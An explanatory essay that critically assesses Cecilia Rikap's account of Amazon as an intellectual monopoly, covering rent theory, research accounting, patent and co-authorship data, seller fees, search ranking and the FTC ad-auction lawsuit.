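# Cecilia Rikap's analysis of Amazon as an intellectual monopoly

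## What Rikap means by intellectual monopoly, rent and predation

Amazon began as an online bookshop. It now runs a marketplace where it sells alongside independent businesses, and it rents out computing power over the internet through Amazon Web Services (AWS). Its market value rose through the 2010s, and on one day in December 2018 it passed Apple to become the most valuable listed company in the world. Yet it reported thin profits over those years, and net losses in 2012 and 2014. In *Amazon* (2022), Cecilia Rikap set out to explain this mismatch. Part of her explanation concerns how companies account for research spending, but the larger part is a theory of where Amazon's income comes from. She argues that Amazon grows by turning knowledge and data, including knowledge produced by other organisations, into assets that it alone controls, and by taking value from firms that depend on it.

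Rikap is an economist who earned her doctorate at the University of Buenos Aires. She worked for Argentina's national research council and taught at City, University of London, before moving to University College London, where she heads research at the Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose. Her article appeared online in *Competition & Change* in June 2020 and in a numbered issue in 2022. She has since extended the argument in further papers and a 2026 book, *The Rulers*.

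### Intangible assets and the rents they earn

An intangible asset is something without physical form, such as software, a database, a patent or know-how, that a firm controls and earns from. Knowledge becomes an asset only when someone has the power to keep others from using it. Without that power, nobody can charge for it, because one person's use of an algorithm leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Rikap takes this point from the American economist Thorstein Veblen. Veblen (1908) described technological knowledge as a common stock, produced by the community, that people need to make a living. He attributed employers' strong position to their ownership of the equipment needed to use that stock effectively. In Rikap's reading, which follows a later thesis by A. I. Baranes, intangible assets give their owner a right to exclude others, and this exclusion creates artificial scarcity.

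The income that follows is an intellectual rent, which is what a firm gets by shutting others out of knowledge, beyond the normal return on producing something. Baines and Hager (2024) point out in *Rentiership and intellectual monopoly in contemporary capitalism* that Veblen, by contrast, used the word "rent" only for land. For corporations, he used the term "differential advantage", which he traced to their power to restrict production.

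An intellectual monopoly is a firm that persistently draws a large share of its profit from such rents. The economist Ugo Pagano made the idea prominent. In *The crisis of intellectual monopoly capitalism* (2014), he meant mainly legal monopolies, which patents and copyrights create and which the 1994 world trade agreement on intellectual property extended across borders. Private ownership of a piece of knowledge limits what people may do everywhere at once, whereas a machine stands in one place and a competitor can build another.

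Rikap finds this too narrow, because a firm can also keep knowledge secret or hold it as unwritten skill. She therefore builds on a wider scheme from Durand and Milberg. Their 2019 paper, *Intellectual monopoly in global value chains*, studies production networks in which a lead firm such as Apple designs and sells products that suppliers elsewhere manufacture, and it distinguishes four rents.

Legal rents come from patents, copyrights and trademarks. Amazon, for example, patented the technologies underlying its Kindle e-reader. Durand and Milberg's "vertical natural monopoly" rents go to the firm that ties a chain of suppliers together. The information systems and know-how for this are expensive to build but cheap to extend to another supplier, which favours the firm that built them first. Rikap stresses one ingredient, "know-who", which is exclusive knowledge of which outside organisation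 can do which step. For example, outside developers write apps for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, while Amazon keeps the overview.

"Intangibles-differential" rents arise because software scales better than warehouses. Suppose a retailer spends $100 million on an ordering system. The system costs $10 per order over ten million orders, but only ten cents per order over a billion. A van and driver cost roughly the same per parcel at either volume. As sales grow, the software's owner captures the gains. Durand and Milberg mention the rivalry between Walmart and Amazon when discussing this rent, but Rikap omits it from her summary of Amazon's sources of income.

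Rikap gives the most weight to data-driven rents, which come from exclusive access to a continuing flow of data that feeds further innovation. When a customer buys running shoes on Amazon, the site suggests sportswear, and Amazon can learn from what the customer does next, which no rival shop can observe. Rikap insists that data alone creates no barrier, because the firm also needs algorithms that keep turning the data into new products and services. She notes in *From global value chains to corporate production and innovation systems* (2022) that Amazon keeps its most advanced algorithms secret, and that AWS customers can rent some of them without seeing how they work.

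### The two stages

In Rikap's model, a firm's path to intellectual monopoly begins with what she calls a blockbuster idea, one it can carry through with its own staff and subsidiaries. The product earns a rent for as long as nobody can copy it. The company then tries to have its next innovation ready before competitors catch up with the last. It has a head start because new knowledge builds on old. People who have just solved one problem are better placed to absorb the next, and a laggard may lack the minimum knowledge it needs even to imitate. During this first stage, the firm collects rents but takes nothing directly from other organisations. It gains value through market exchange, as buyers pay more than they would if others could offer the same thing.

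In the second stage, the firm assigns parts of its research to universities, start-ups and other companies, which together form its innovation network. A new idea may now come from any of them. The firm sets the general direction and the results it wants, leaves its partners some freedom in how to achieve them, and keeps most of the returns. Rikap speaks of predation only at this stage.

The stages come in this order because a company that outsources part of a project may see another company capture the result, which is a serious risk for a firm with a small lead. A firm far ahead can take that risk, since a partner that has built one component still lacks the other components, the data and the route to customers. Each successful round of outsourcing widens the lead and makes the next round safer. Rival monopolies may also develop general infrastructure together, because no single leader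 can make exclusive use of it.

Rikap presents her model in abstract terms and sets no threshold, in sales, patents or partners, at which a firm passes from one stage to the other. The model is therefore more useful for interpreting a company whose dominance is undisputed than for identifying the next dominant company.

### Predation and predatory pricing

Veblen used the word predation for a direct show of superior force. Rikap adapts it to describe an economic relation, which she calls spoliation, or plunder. In this relation, one firm plans the activity of other firms and institutions that it does not own, and takes part of the value or knowledge they produce. She applies the term to Amazon's relations with its research partners, its suppliers and the independent sellers on its marketplace.

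Predation in Rikap's sense differs from what antitrust lawyers call predatory pricing, the offence of selling below cost to remove a competitor and then making customers pay for it. In an invented example, a large retailer buys nappies at $20 a box and sells them at $16. It loses $4 million on a million boxes, and a smaller rival that cannot absorb such losses closes. The retailer then charges $24 and sells two million boxes a year, which brings in $8 million above cost and recovers its loss in six months.

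Suppose a company asks a university laboratory to develop a sorting method for warehouses. The company chooses the problem and pays the laboratory $1 million, which covers its costs. The method saves the company $10 million a year. The company alone owns the patent, and the laboratory gets a publication. In Rikap's sense this is predation, because the company planned the work and kept nearly all the proceeds. It is predation even though nobody sold anything below cost, no competitor closed, and shoppers may even pay less. Unlike predatory pricing, which succeeds when the victim goes out of business, this arrangement can continue only if the laboratory survives.

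A single company can engage in both kinds of predation. Rikap cites the legal scholar Lina Khan on Quidsi, an online seller of baby products. Amazon undercut Quidsi's prices until its owners sold the business to Amazon. This resembles the kind of predation antitrust lawyers describe much more than the kind involving a laboratory.

Rikap also calls predation and rent-taking zero-sum, meaning that whatever the monopoly gains, somebody else loses. The laboratory example shows how much this depends on what would have happened otherwise. The researchers lost a lot of money if they would have found the method anyway and licensed it to several warehouse firms. But if they needed the company's data and direction to find it, they lost no income they could have earned without the company, though they may still have received a poor share of what the two sides made together.

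### Planning beyond what Amazon owns

Adam Smith's "invisible hand" stands for an economy in which the market brings supply and demand together without anyone planning the whole. The business historian Alfred Chandler argued that in the large modern corporation, the "visible hand" of managers took over the coordination that markets had performed between separate businesses. Managers could do this because the corporation was vertically integrated, meaning it owned the successive steps of production and distribution.

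Rikap sees Amazon as a new kind of visible hand. Chandler's managers steered supply, while Amazon also influences demand by predicting what individual customers will want and deciding which goods appear first when they search. It also coordinates resources that belong to others. A seller on the marketplace owns its stock and bears the loss if nobody buys, but Amazon sets the conditions of sale and presses for low prices. In her later paper, Rikap describes firms in this position using a distinction from the economist Charles Bettelheim. They have possession of their equipment, meaning they can use it, but they lack full property because they have lost part of the power to dispose of what it produces. Often their only choice is to accept or refuse a contract that the leading firm has written.

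Rikap's own example supports only part of this. She reports that in the first weeks of the 2020 lockdowns, Amazon suspended sales of non-essential goods and soon afterwards hired 175,000 more workers. The suspension is good evidence that Amazon can set rules for a whole market. But the surge in orders surprised Amazon, which counts against the claim that it anticipates demand, and Chandler's managers would also have hired to meet a surge. Rikap also lists storage, distribution and data centres among the activities that Amazon keeps in-house. Amazon therefore differs from Chandler's firm in degree. It is heavily integrated in logistics and computing, and uses that base to steer businesses it does not own.

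### Telling a rent from a reward

A company has earned some reward if it invents something useful, or if it picks capable partners, bears the risk of failure and combines their work. For her argument, Rikap needs a way to determine which part of such a company's income is rent.

Baines and Hager doubt that anyone can identify rent in company accounts. They quote the economist Beth Stratford, who sees "no practical way to distinguish the rent component" in an income, and they review existing definitions. Mainstream economists define rent as payment above the competitive price, but actual prices already reflect unequal control over scarce assets, so they make a poor benchmark. The geographer Brett Christophers defines rent as income from a scarce asset under limited competition. Baines and Hager reply that every private asset is scarce to some degree and that hardly any market has perfect competition.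 The social theorist Andrew Sayer accepts that the line is fuzzy and would concentrate on the most egregious cases. Baines and Hager think this is too little for a concept meant to describe a whole economy.

Rikap's clearest criterion comes from a later paper, *Intellectual monopolies as a new pattern of innovation and technological regime* (2024). The economist Joseph Schumpeter had treated the innovator's extra profit as temporary, and his followers drew two patterns from his work. In one, small newcomers innovate and displace established firms. In the other, large firms innovate in their own laboratories, and imitators take longer to catch up. Rikap adds a third pattern, in which a leading firm turns the innovator's temporary profit into a permanent flow of rents by capturing what many other organisations help to produce. Used as a test, this makes a return suspect if it lasts and the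 firm keeps renewing it with other people's knowledge. Rikap herself uses "rent" more broadly, since a firm in the first stage of her model collects rents on ideas entirely its own.

Neither half of the test is enough alone. A company that brings out a better product every year may earn high returns for two decades as a series of separate rewards. Every inventor draws on outside knowledge, and builders and publishers make a living by organising other people's work. Applying the test to Amazon would require data on its returns over many years, with research spending counted the same way throughout. One would also need to know who contributed to the inventions behind those returns, what they received in money, data or access to computing, and what terms they could have had elsewhere. Finally, one would need some evidence that exclusion is holding rivals back. The best evidence would be whether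 competitors caught up after a patent lapsed or a regulator opened up the data.

Rikap's 2024 analysis of 498,929 patents from 2013 and 2022, in four sectors, covers part of this. In digital data processing, her stand-in for information technology, the top 1% of patent owners held about 60% of the patents in both years, even though organisations absent in 2013 accounted for 42% of the patents in 2022. But only four of the ten largest patent owners stayed in the top ten, compared with eight of ten in engines, pumps and turbines, where she expects large firms to innovate in-house. Apple, Intel, LG and Canon dropped out, and Chinese organisations moved in. Rikap regards the main newcomers as intellectual monopolies in their own right. She may be right, but that would mean intellectual monopoly has persisted while some of the companies holding it have changed, which weakens the case for a permanent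 flow of rents to any one company.

Baines and Hager would rather track a process than sort income into rent and profit. They use the term "rentierization" when a firm's net profit margin rises and its dividends and share buybacks also rise relative to its capital spending. If its intangible assets are growing relative to its physical ones, and its market value relative to the economy, they call the result intellectual monopolization. Most of the data this requires is in published accounts. But Amazon fits the measure poorly over the period Rikap's article covers, because it reported thin margins and reinvested most of its surplus. Under Baines and Hager's scheme, it would count for much of that period as a growth company, one that gives up current margins and payouts to expand.

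## Amazon's research spending, patents and academic partners

Amazon's thin margins came partly from an accounting rule. When a company buys a warehouse, it records an asset and deducts the cost from profit gradually over the building's life. But it generally has to deduct the whole cost of paying engineers to develop a robot from that year's profit, because nobody can know in advance whether the research will produce anything valuable. Rikap notes that since 2013 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis has instead counted research as investment when measuring the economy as a whole, and she applies the same idea to Amazon.

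### Research as an investment

Amazon publishes no separate figure for research. Amazon's filings include it in a larger item called "Technology and content". Rikap adds the whole of this item to net income and divides the sum by net sales:

(net income + technology and content) / net sales

For 2018, Amazon reported net income of $10.1 billion on net sales of $232.9 billion, a margin of 4.3%. Its *2018 Annual Report* lists technology and content expenses of $28.8 billion. Adding these expenses to net income gives $38.9 billion, or 16.7% of net sales. Calculated this way, Amazon's margin was positive in every year from 2002 to 2018, including the years in which it reported net losses.

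Rikap's footnotes show that the item also covers most of the costs of running AWS, including servers, networking equipment and the depreciation of data centres. About a tenth of it consists of share awards to technical staff. She argues that the AWS costs are investments too. But depreciation is the yearly charge for an investment that Amazon has already recorded as an asset, so adding it back means assuming that servers never wear out.

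Software and know-how also go out of date, and a company that records them as assets has to write them down, as it does with a warehouse. Suppose each year's spending on technology and content loses its value evenly over five years, starting in the year Amazon spends the money. That spending was $9.3 billion in 2014, $12.5 billion in 2015, $16.1 billion in 2016 and $22.6 billion in 2017. With the 2018 figure, the total is about $89 billion, and a fifth of that is $17.9 billion. Subtracting this charge from $38.9 billion leaves a profit of $21 billion. The profit is lower if only half of this spending counts as research. These calculations ignore tax.

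| Treatment of technology and content, 2018 | Profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| All charged at once, as reported | $10.1bn | 4.3% |
| Half written down over five years | $15.6bn | 6.7% |
| All written down over five years | $21.0bn | 9.0% |
| All added back, as Rikap does | $38.9bn | 16.7% |

Rikap is therefore right that the rule made Amazon look less profitable, but her method exaggerates the effect. The correction also depends on how fast spending grows. If Amazon had spent $28.8 billion in each of the five years, the yearly write-down would also have been $28.8 billion, and profit would have stayed at $10.1 billion. A large gap between the two margins shows that spending was rising fast, not that the research earned a rent.

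Amazon's profits are no longer low. Its net income reached $77.7 billion in 2025 on sales of $716.9 billion, an unadjusted margin of 10.8%, according to Publishers Weekly's *Amazon Posts Record Results*. Amazon (2026) reported operating income of $27.5 billion for the second quarter of 2026, 43% more than a year earlier.

Rikap also suggested that Amazon might prefer to report low profits because they attract less attention from regulators. Her most recent example was Amazon's warning in spring 2020 that it might make an operating loss in the following quarter, despite record sales, because of $4 billion in extra costs for protecting workers and delivering orders. She offers no evidence that Amazon kept its reported profits low on purpose, and heavy investment would also have produced low profits. Amazon's later profits are consistent with investing first and earning afterwards, which either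 a monopolist or an ordinary successful company could do.

### The content of Amazon's patents

Because little can be learned from spending totals about what Amazon was developing, Rikap also examined its patents from 1996 to February 2018. She used text-analysis software to extract the thousand most frequent phrases of up to six words from their titles and abstracts, treating variants such as "data stored" and "store data" as one phrase. She excluded single words and stock patent phrases, which left 901 phrases.

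Rikap then divided the patents into three periods and mapped the hundred phrases that most often occurred together in each period. Phrases that regularly appear in the same patents form a cluster, which she interprets as a technology or a research priority. She also tried two periods, which hid changes of direction, and four, which added little.

In the first period, 1996 to 2004, the clusters concern searching an online shop and recommending goods to its users. The second period, 2005 to 2011, adds advertising, the technologies behind the Kindle and inventory management, and most of the patents that mention "web services" date from these years. From 2012 to February 2018, warehouse inventions continue, data storage forms its own cluster, and terms related to machine learning become prominent. Only the cluster around search engines and user queries appears in all three periods.

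The word "data" occurs in 70 of the 901 phrases. Amazon obtained 2 patents containing one of those 70 phrases in 1998 and 312 in 2017. Rikap calls this a clear sign of the link between data and innovation at Amazon. But Amazon's total patenting also grew steeply, and she does not give these patents' share of each year's total. Her counts of them for 1998 to 2017 add up to 1,297, roughly an eighth of the whole portfolio.

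"Data" is also an ordinary word in computing, so a patent on storing files for cloud customers counts as much as one on predicting what a shopper will buy next, although only the second depends on watching shoppers. The analysis is good evidence that Amazon moved from running a shop to developing general computing technology. It is much weaker evidence about rents, and Rikap points out that one patent can earn a great deal while a thousand others earn nothing.

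### Joint papers and patent ownership

Rikap's main evidence that Amazon takes knowledge from its research partners comes from comparing the organisations that write papers with Amazon with those that own patents with it. She took the papers from Web of Science, a database of academic publications. Amazon published 20 papers in 2012 and 121 in 2017. Up to 2018, its co-authors came from almost 600 organisations, including universities, start-ups, public research bodies and rivals such as Google and Microsoft.

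Every paper in this collection has an Amazon author, so a map of all the links would connect Amazon to every other organisation. Rikap restricted her map to Amazon and its 49 most frequent partners. She also used a chi-square measure, which favours links between organisations that publish together often relative to each one's total links. This reveals partners that act as bridges. For example, Amazon wrote papers with the University of Maryland, and some of these also had authors from Korea University, which links Amazon to the University of Pennsylvania. Rikap sees such a network as evidence of Amazon's "know-who".

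Of the 10,243 patents Amazon owned in February 2018, however, it shared only 13 with other companies, including Oracle and Samsung, and none with universities (Rikap and Lundvall, 2022, *Big tech, knowledge predation and the implications for development*). Rikap concludes that Amazon captures rents from knowledge its partners helped to produce, which is the predation described in the second stage of her model.

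Rikap's conclusion depends on joint research having led to patents, but she doesn't trace any paper to a patent. Rikap and Lundvall count 719 co-authored Amazon papers up to 2019. Even if each had led to a patent, those patents would make up only about 7% of the portfolio. Much of the joint research was also too recent to have produced a patent on Rikap's list, which ends in February 2018. Three-quarters of the papers in her collection appeared between 2014 and 2018, and patent offices often take two years or more to grant an application.

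A better test of Rikap's claim would use the names of inventors. US law requires a patent to name everyone who helped conceive the invention, and those people hold the rights until they sign them over. A university researcher who invented something with Amazon's staff should therefore be named on the patent even if Amazon owns all of it. Rikap examined only the owners, so she cannot distinguish researchers who contributed nothing to a patented invention from those who contributed and then gave up their rights. Only the second group would support her claim, and even they may have been paid by Amazon or hold their own patents on related work.

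Companies also have an ordinary reason to avoid joint ownership. In the United States, each co-owner of a patent can normally use and license it without the other's consent and without sharing the income, so a company that has paid for research will usually want sole ownership or an exclusive licence. Amazon's competitors can read the papers and use the results too. If Amazon profits more from those results than others do, it must be because it can combine them with its other assets.

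Rikap reports that Amazon co-owned 3,363 patents, about a third of the total, with individuals, but this is probably an artefact of how ownership was recorded. The patents list 10,361 individual names, about three each. Jeff Bezos appears on 68 of them, and twelve other people appear on 40 or more. Using LinkedIn and ResearchGate, Rikap found that all twelve had worked for Amazon or a company it acquired. Until September 2012, US rules required inventors to apply for patents in their own names even when their employer was going to own them. Databases that merge applicants with owners would therefore show employees as co-owners. Rikap does not check the names against official records of patent transfers, which would settle the matter. If this explanation is right, Amazon holds its patents even more exclusively than her figures suggest. The check would also matter for her comparison of partners,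 which relies on the same ownership data.

For more direct evidence on the terms partners get, Rikap and Lundvall cite interviews with academics funded by technology companies, which the journalist Gabriel Popkin published in 2019. The companies typically invite proposals once a year and award small grants. Amazon funded 49 of the more than 800 applications to one of its calls. The companies avoided discussing new products with the researchers, gave them no access to internal data and did not usually share profits from products based on their work. Rikap and Lundvall point out that such grants cost less than hiring staff and give a company access to experts in many fields.

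This is much better evidence than patent counts that the bargain is unequal. It is weaker evidence that the companies plan the research, because the academics proposed the projects themselves. A company that chooses 49 of 800 proposals does influence what research gets done, but it does so by selecting among proposals, as public funding agencies also do.

### Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Rikap and Lundvall extended the comparison to Google and Microsoft. They argue that each company runs a "corporate innovation system", their term for a company's laboratories and innovation networks combined. They found the same pattern in all three companies.

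| Company | Papers to 2019 | With outside co-authors | Patents to 2017 | Co-owned with other organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 824 | 87.3% | 10,063 | 0.1% |
| Microsoft | 17,405 | 78.3% | 76,109 | 0.2% |
| Google | 6,447 | 82.3% | 25,538 | 0.3% |

They measure how one-sided each company's collaborations are by dividing its share of co-authored papers by its share of co-owned patents. Their percentages give a ratio of about 870 for Amazon, 390 for Microsoft and 270 for Google, although their published table shows values a hundred times larger. The ratio would mean more if they had also calculated it for companies without market power. If a medium-sized software firm also writes most of its papers with universities and owns nearly all its patents alone, the pattern reflects how companies generally handle patents.

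The companies differ much more in how much they publish. Up to 2019, Amazon had produced about 8 papers for every 100 patents it held at the end of 2017, compared with 23 for Microsoft and 25 for Google. This fits Rikap's account of Amazon's approach to AI. *Varieties of corporate innovation systems and their interplay with global and national systems* (Rikap, 2024) calls it "secrecy", meaning that Amazon takes in as much outside knowledge as it can and lets out as little as possible. Rikap calls Google's approach "university", because of its focus on fundamental research and its central place in the field, and Microsoft's "frenemy", because it works with direct competitors and many Chinese organisations. Facebook has the narrowest network and concentrates on applications.

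Her earlier article included a hint of Amazon's secrecy, a former employee's 2014 remark that staff went to scientific conferences to hear other people's ideas and seldom presented their own work. Amazon's output of papers then rose quickly, so the secrecy label works better as a comparison with Google and Microsoft than as a description of a ban on publishing. According to the 2024 article, Google's ways of appropriating knowledge were not giving it clear business advantages, so a company can absorb a great deal of outside research without earning an obvious rent from it.

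Amazon also has ties to universities through scholars who work for it part-time. *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*, Rikap's report for the British think tank Common Wealth, examines presentations at 14 leading AI conferences between 2012 and 2020. Around 100 universities and public research organisations had scholars with a second affiliation at Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Meta. Google and Microsoft had more of these arrangements than Amazon or Meta. The scholars keep their academic standing and their students while a company pays them, often very well, for part-time work.

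Rikap argues that dual affiliations help the companies steer AI research and obtain its results. They also complicate her count of partners. A professor who signs a paper with both affiliations makes it look like a collaboration between a university and Amazon, even if nobody else at the university took part. It is hard to describe such a professor as a victim of predation. The university may fit that description better if it pays for the training and the laboratory while the company gets the most valuable ideas.

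Other researchers have confirmed that the collaborations are extensive. In *The knowledge base of Big Tech* (2025), Mendonça, Silva and Damásio analysed more than 50,000 publications by Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft. They included conference papers, an important outlet in computer science, and covered a longer period than Rikap and Lundvall had. They found that the companies' research grew in volume, variety and quality, and that the companies worked mostly with American universities, especially in California. The researchers say little about who profits from this work. They conclude that such companies may be "intellectual monopolies" but are not "intellectual monoliths", which agrees with Rikap's finding that the companies' strategies differ.

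### Knowledge that companies give away

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that opposes breaking up large technology companies, sees the same research as a public benefit. Its *Tip of the Iceberg* (October 2025) puts the research spending of the five largest companies at $227 billion in 2024, more than the US government's budget for non-defence research. ITIF argues that much of the knowledge this produces reaches others. Google's parent company released more than 500 papers at leading AI conferences in 2023. Google and Meta also gave away TensorFlow and PyTorch, software that saves thousands of organisations from writing the basic code for AI themselves. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the structures of 200 million proteins, which researchers use for free in the search for new medicines.

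ITIF does not discuss Rikap, but her Common Wealth report had already addressed this kind of argument. In her view, companies release the parts whose wide use makes what they keep more valuable. When outside programmers adopt a company's free software, it becomes a standard, and their products fit easily with the company's paid services. The programmers also improve the code without pay. In 2018, according to Common Wealth, 59% of the contributors to Microsoft's vscode, a popular tool for writing software, did not work for Microsoft. Figures in Rikap and Lundvall's paper suggest that this was a minimum. The project had 19,000 contributors and Microsoft had 7,700 registered developers, so the outside share would be 59% if every one of those developers worked on vscode.

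Both accounts can be true of the same software. A start-up that uses PyTorch saves a great deal of work, and Meta benefits when the start-up adopts its standard. That both sides gain, even if Meta gains more, is a problem for Rikap's description of predation as zero-sum. Meta also cannot charge for access to code that anyone may download, so any rent must come from something else that a company still controls, such as data or the computing power needed to run the software.

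ITIF's case for openness applies least to Amazon. Its main examples of published research and free software come from Google, Meta and Microsoft, as one would expect if Rikap's "secrecy" label is correct. For Amazon, ITIF points to robotics engineers who later take their skills to other employers, and to researchers' subsidised access to quantum computers. It also praises Amazon's persistence with Alexa, which it says advanced speech recognition. The division that makes Alexa devices lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, because Amazon sold them at or below cost and the expected income from voice shopping never arrived. Rikap's recalculation would add back to profit any of this money that Amazon booked under technology and content.

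## Amazon and its third-party sellers

Rikap accuses Amazon of preying on the independent businesses that sell on its marketplace, as well as on its research partners. She has almost no data of her own on sellers, because the patents and scientific papers she analyzes don't cover them. She relies on journalism, a blog post on Amazon's payment terms, other academics' work and, above all, Lina Khan's *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017). Khan later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for competition and consumer protection, when it sued Amazon in 2023. The lawsuit and Rikap's article therefore share some of their reasoning, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent analyses would be.

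Rikap writes that third-party sellers accounted for 58% of the units sold on Amazon in 2018. This figure, one of the few she takes from Amazon itself, is actually their share of sales value. In his letter to shareholders for that year, Jeff Bezos reported physical sales of $160 billion for sellers and $117 billion for Amazon. Sellers also accounted for more than half of the units, at 52% or 53% in Amazon's quarterly results.

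### Fees, payment and price

Rikap starts from the size of the marketplace, arguing that sellers accept Amazon's fees and conditions because they cannot find as many shoppers elsewhere. If a seller charges $20 for a lamp, Amazon might take $3 in commission, $5.50 for storage and delivery, and $1.50 for advertising, leaving the seller $10 to cover everything else. Knox (2026), in *Amazon’s Monopoly Problem Is Growing*, puts Amazon's take at around half of what sellers earn on the site, citing research by his own organisation and others.

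Not all of that half is rent, since a seller has to pay somebody to store and deliver the lamp. Rikap does not estimate how much of it is rent.

Rikap also counts delayed payment as a way of taking value, because Amazon pays sellers some time after customers pay. If the delay had averaged two weeks in 2018, Amazon would have held about $6 billion of sellers' money at any time, before deducting fees. At 3% interest, that would have earned about $180 million a year. This is little compared with the fees, but a small business may have to borrow to buy its next batch of stock while it waits to be paid. Knox reports that Amazon has recently begun holding some earnings for days or weeks longer.

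The third mechanism is pressure to lower prices. Rikap argues that lower prices bring Amazon more sales but reduce what the seller earns on each one. Suppose the lamp costs the seller $12, including delivery, and Amazon takes 15% of the price. At $20, the seller sells 1,000 lamps and makes $5,000, and Amazon collects $3,000. At $18, the seller sells 1,300 lamps. Amazon's commission rises to $3,510, but the seller's profit falls to $4,290. Amazon gains from the lower price because it takes a share of revenue and bears none of the cost of making the lamps.

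Rikap expects squeezed firms to pass part of the burden to their workers through lower wages and worse conditions. She adds that the low pay of temporary staff in Amazon's own warehouses also helps keep prices down. Her evidence on the warehouses is a magazine report about retired people who live in vans and take seasonal jobs there. For suppliers' workers, she relies on general studies of global production rather than wage data from firms that sell through Amazon.

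### Search ranking and paid placement

To illustrate Amazon's control over what shoppers see, Rikap cites its 2014 dispute with the publisher Hachette. During the dispute, Amazon raised the prices of Hachette's books, delayed their delivery and steered customers towards other publishers. Hachette was a supplier rather than a marketplace seller, but Amazon can use the same methods against either.

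Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Alexander MacKay later provided better evidence on ranking in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023), using records of what volunteers saw when they searched the site. Amazon's own brands ranked higher than products with similar observable features. The boost was 30% to 60% as large as the boost from a sponsored position. The researchers could not rule out that shoppers prefer Amazon's brands for reasons that the recorded features miss.

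When several sellers offer the same product, Amazon also chooses whose offer appears in the "Buy Box", the panel with the "Add to Cart" and "Buy Now" buttons. GeekWire, citing the FTC's complaint, reported that nearly 98% of purchases go through this panel.

Sellers can bid in an auction for a better position. On August 31, 2026, the FTC and 22 states sued Amazon over how it runs those auctions. TechSpot explains the allegation with two bids, of $15 and $12. The higher bidder would normally pay $12.01, just above the rival's bid. The FTC alleges that Amazon used a "soft reserve", a minimum price that it set after bidding had ended. With a soft reserve of $14, the winner would pay $1.99 more.

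Under the ordinary rule, an advertiser can safely bid what a click is worth to it, because the rival's bid determines the price. If Amazon can raise the price after seeing the bids, it can capture most of the difference between them. This alleged practice fits Rikap's theory better than high fees do, because it depends on information that only Amazon has.

The plaintiffs put the cost to advertisers at $20 billion or more, according to Reuters' *Amazon sued by FTC, 22 US states over ad sales practices* (2026). They count 1.2 million overcharged customers since 2019. In a later filing they alleged price increases of up to 250%, which Law360's *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%* links to $87 million in extra revenue worldwide. The $87 million is less than half a percent of the $20 billion, so it probably comes from one change to the auctions.

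Amazon denies wrongdoing. According to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sued by FTC Over Claims It Misled Advertisers on Pricing* (2026), the company says that it describes its auctions properly and that the FTC misunderstands how advertisers behave. Amazon also says that its auctions saved advertisers $8 billion over five years, and that the average cost of a click on its search ads, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat from 2019 to 2024. Reuters quotes it as saying that average winning bids fell by 50% from 2019 to 2025.

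Those last two figures do not help Amazon much. If bids halved while the price per click barely moved, the gap between what winners offered and what they paid must have narrowed. Either a soft reserve or closer competition between advertisers would have that effect. The two figures also cover slightly different periods and perhaps different ads. The auction records should settle the question, but no court has yet ruled on it.

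### Sellers' data and copied products

Rikap argues that Amazon watches which of its sellers' products succeed and then enters those markets itself. Sellers who try something new bear the loss if it fails. Suppose a hundred sellers each spend $50,000 on launching a product and five succeed. Amazon can enter those five markets without bearing any of the $4.75 million that the other 95 lost.

Supermarkets also study sales figures before launching their own brands, but they have usually bought the goods on their shelves, so they lose money too if the goods don't sell. On Amazon's marketplace, the seller bears the loss and may also pay Amazon to store the unsold stock.

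In 2019 Amazon told Congress that it used "aggregated" data from sellers when developing its own products. In April 2020 Dana Mattioli of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that aggregation could offer sellers little protection. Mattioli interviewed more than 20 former employees of Amazon's private-label business, which sells goods under Amazon's own brands, and reviewed internal documents. Employees had looked up detailed sales data on a car-boot organiser before Amazon launched similar ones. Fortem, a four-person company in Brooklyn, accounted for nearly all the sales in those data, so the product's total sales were in effect Fortem's own. Amazon replied that it forbade employees to use non-public data on individual sellers in this way, and it opened an internal investigation.

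In November 2020, the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon was using such data to guide its retail business. It closed the case in December 2022 by accepting binding commitments, without finding that Amazon had broken the law. Amazon promised not to use non-public data from independent sellers in its competing retail business, to treat all sellers equally when choosing the Buy Box offer, and to show a second offer when it differed enough from the first in price or delivery. The promise on data lasts five years. Comparing the products Amazon began selling in Europe and the United States before and after 2022 would show whether the data had influenced its choices.

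Rikap cites Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu's *Competing with complementors* (2018) on what happens to sellers when Amazon starts selling the same products. They collected data on 163,853 products, across 22 subcategories, that only third-party sellers offered in June 2013. Ten months later, Amazon had begun selling 4,852 of them, or 3%. It tended to choose popular, well-reviewed products and to avoid those that took sellers more effort to grow. They found that demand rose and shipping costs fell for the products Amazon began selling, compared with similar products it did not sell. The affected sellers became less likely to expand on the platform.

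This supports Rikap's claim that Amazon targets successful products, but it doesn't establish that Amazon used private data to find them, because sales ranks and reviews are public. In most cases, Amazon resold the same item rather than launching a copy. The rise in demand is also hard to interpret, since Amazon may have picked products whose sales were already growing.

Gregory Crawford, Matteo Courthoud, Regina Seibel and Simon Zuzek (2022) found weaker effects in *Amazon Entry on Amazon Marketplace*, a later study of home and kitchen products on Amazon's German site from 2016 to 2021. Amazon's entry mildly expanded the market, and the researchers judged Amazon's choices more consistent with making the marketplace attractive to shoppers than with expropriating merchants. The average effect can differ from the effect on a company like Fortem, for which one product may be most of the business.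 But if entry often enlarges the market, Rikap cannot treat every Amazon sale as one taken from a seller.

### The delivery example

Rikap's fullest example of predation, taken largely from Khan, is parcel delivery. Amazon used its huge shipping volume to get discounts of up to 70% from carriers such as UPS and FedEx. The carriers made up for the lost income by charging other customers more. Amazon then offered rival sellers its own service, Fulfillment by Amazon, which stores, packs and ships their goods. Sellers who wanted to avoid the higher delivery prices became its customers.

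Suppose a carrier normally charges $10 to deliver a parcel. Amazon pays $3, and the carrier raises the price for a small seller to $11. Amazon then offers to deliver the seller's parcel for $6. The seller saves $5, and Amazon keeps $3 towards its warehouses and profit. The seller, a rival of Amazon, now depends on it to reach customers.

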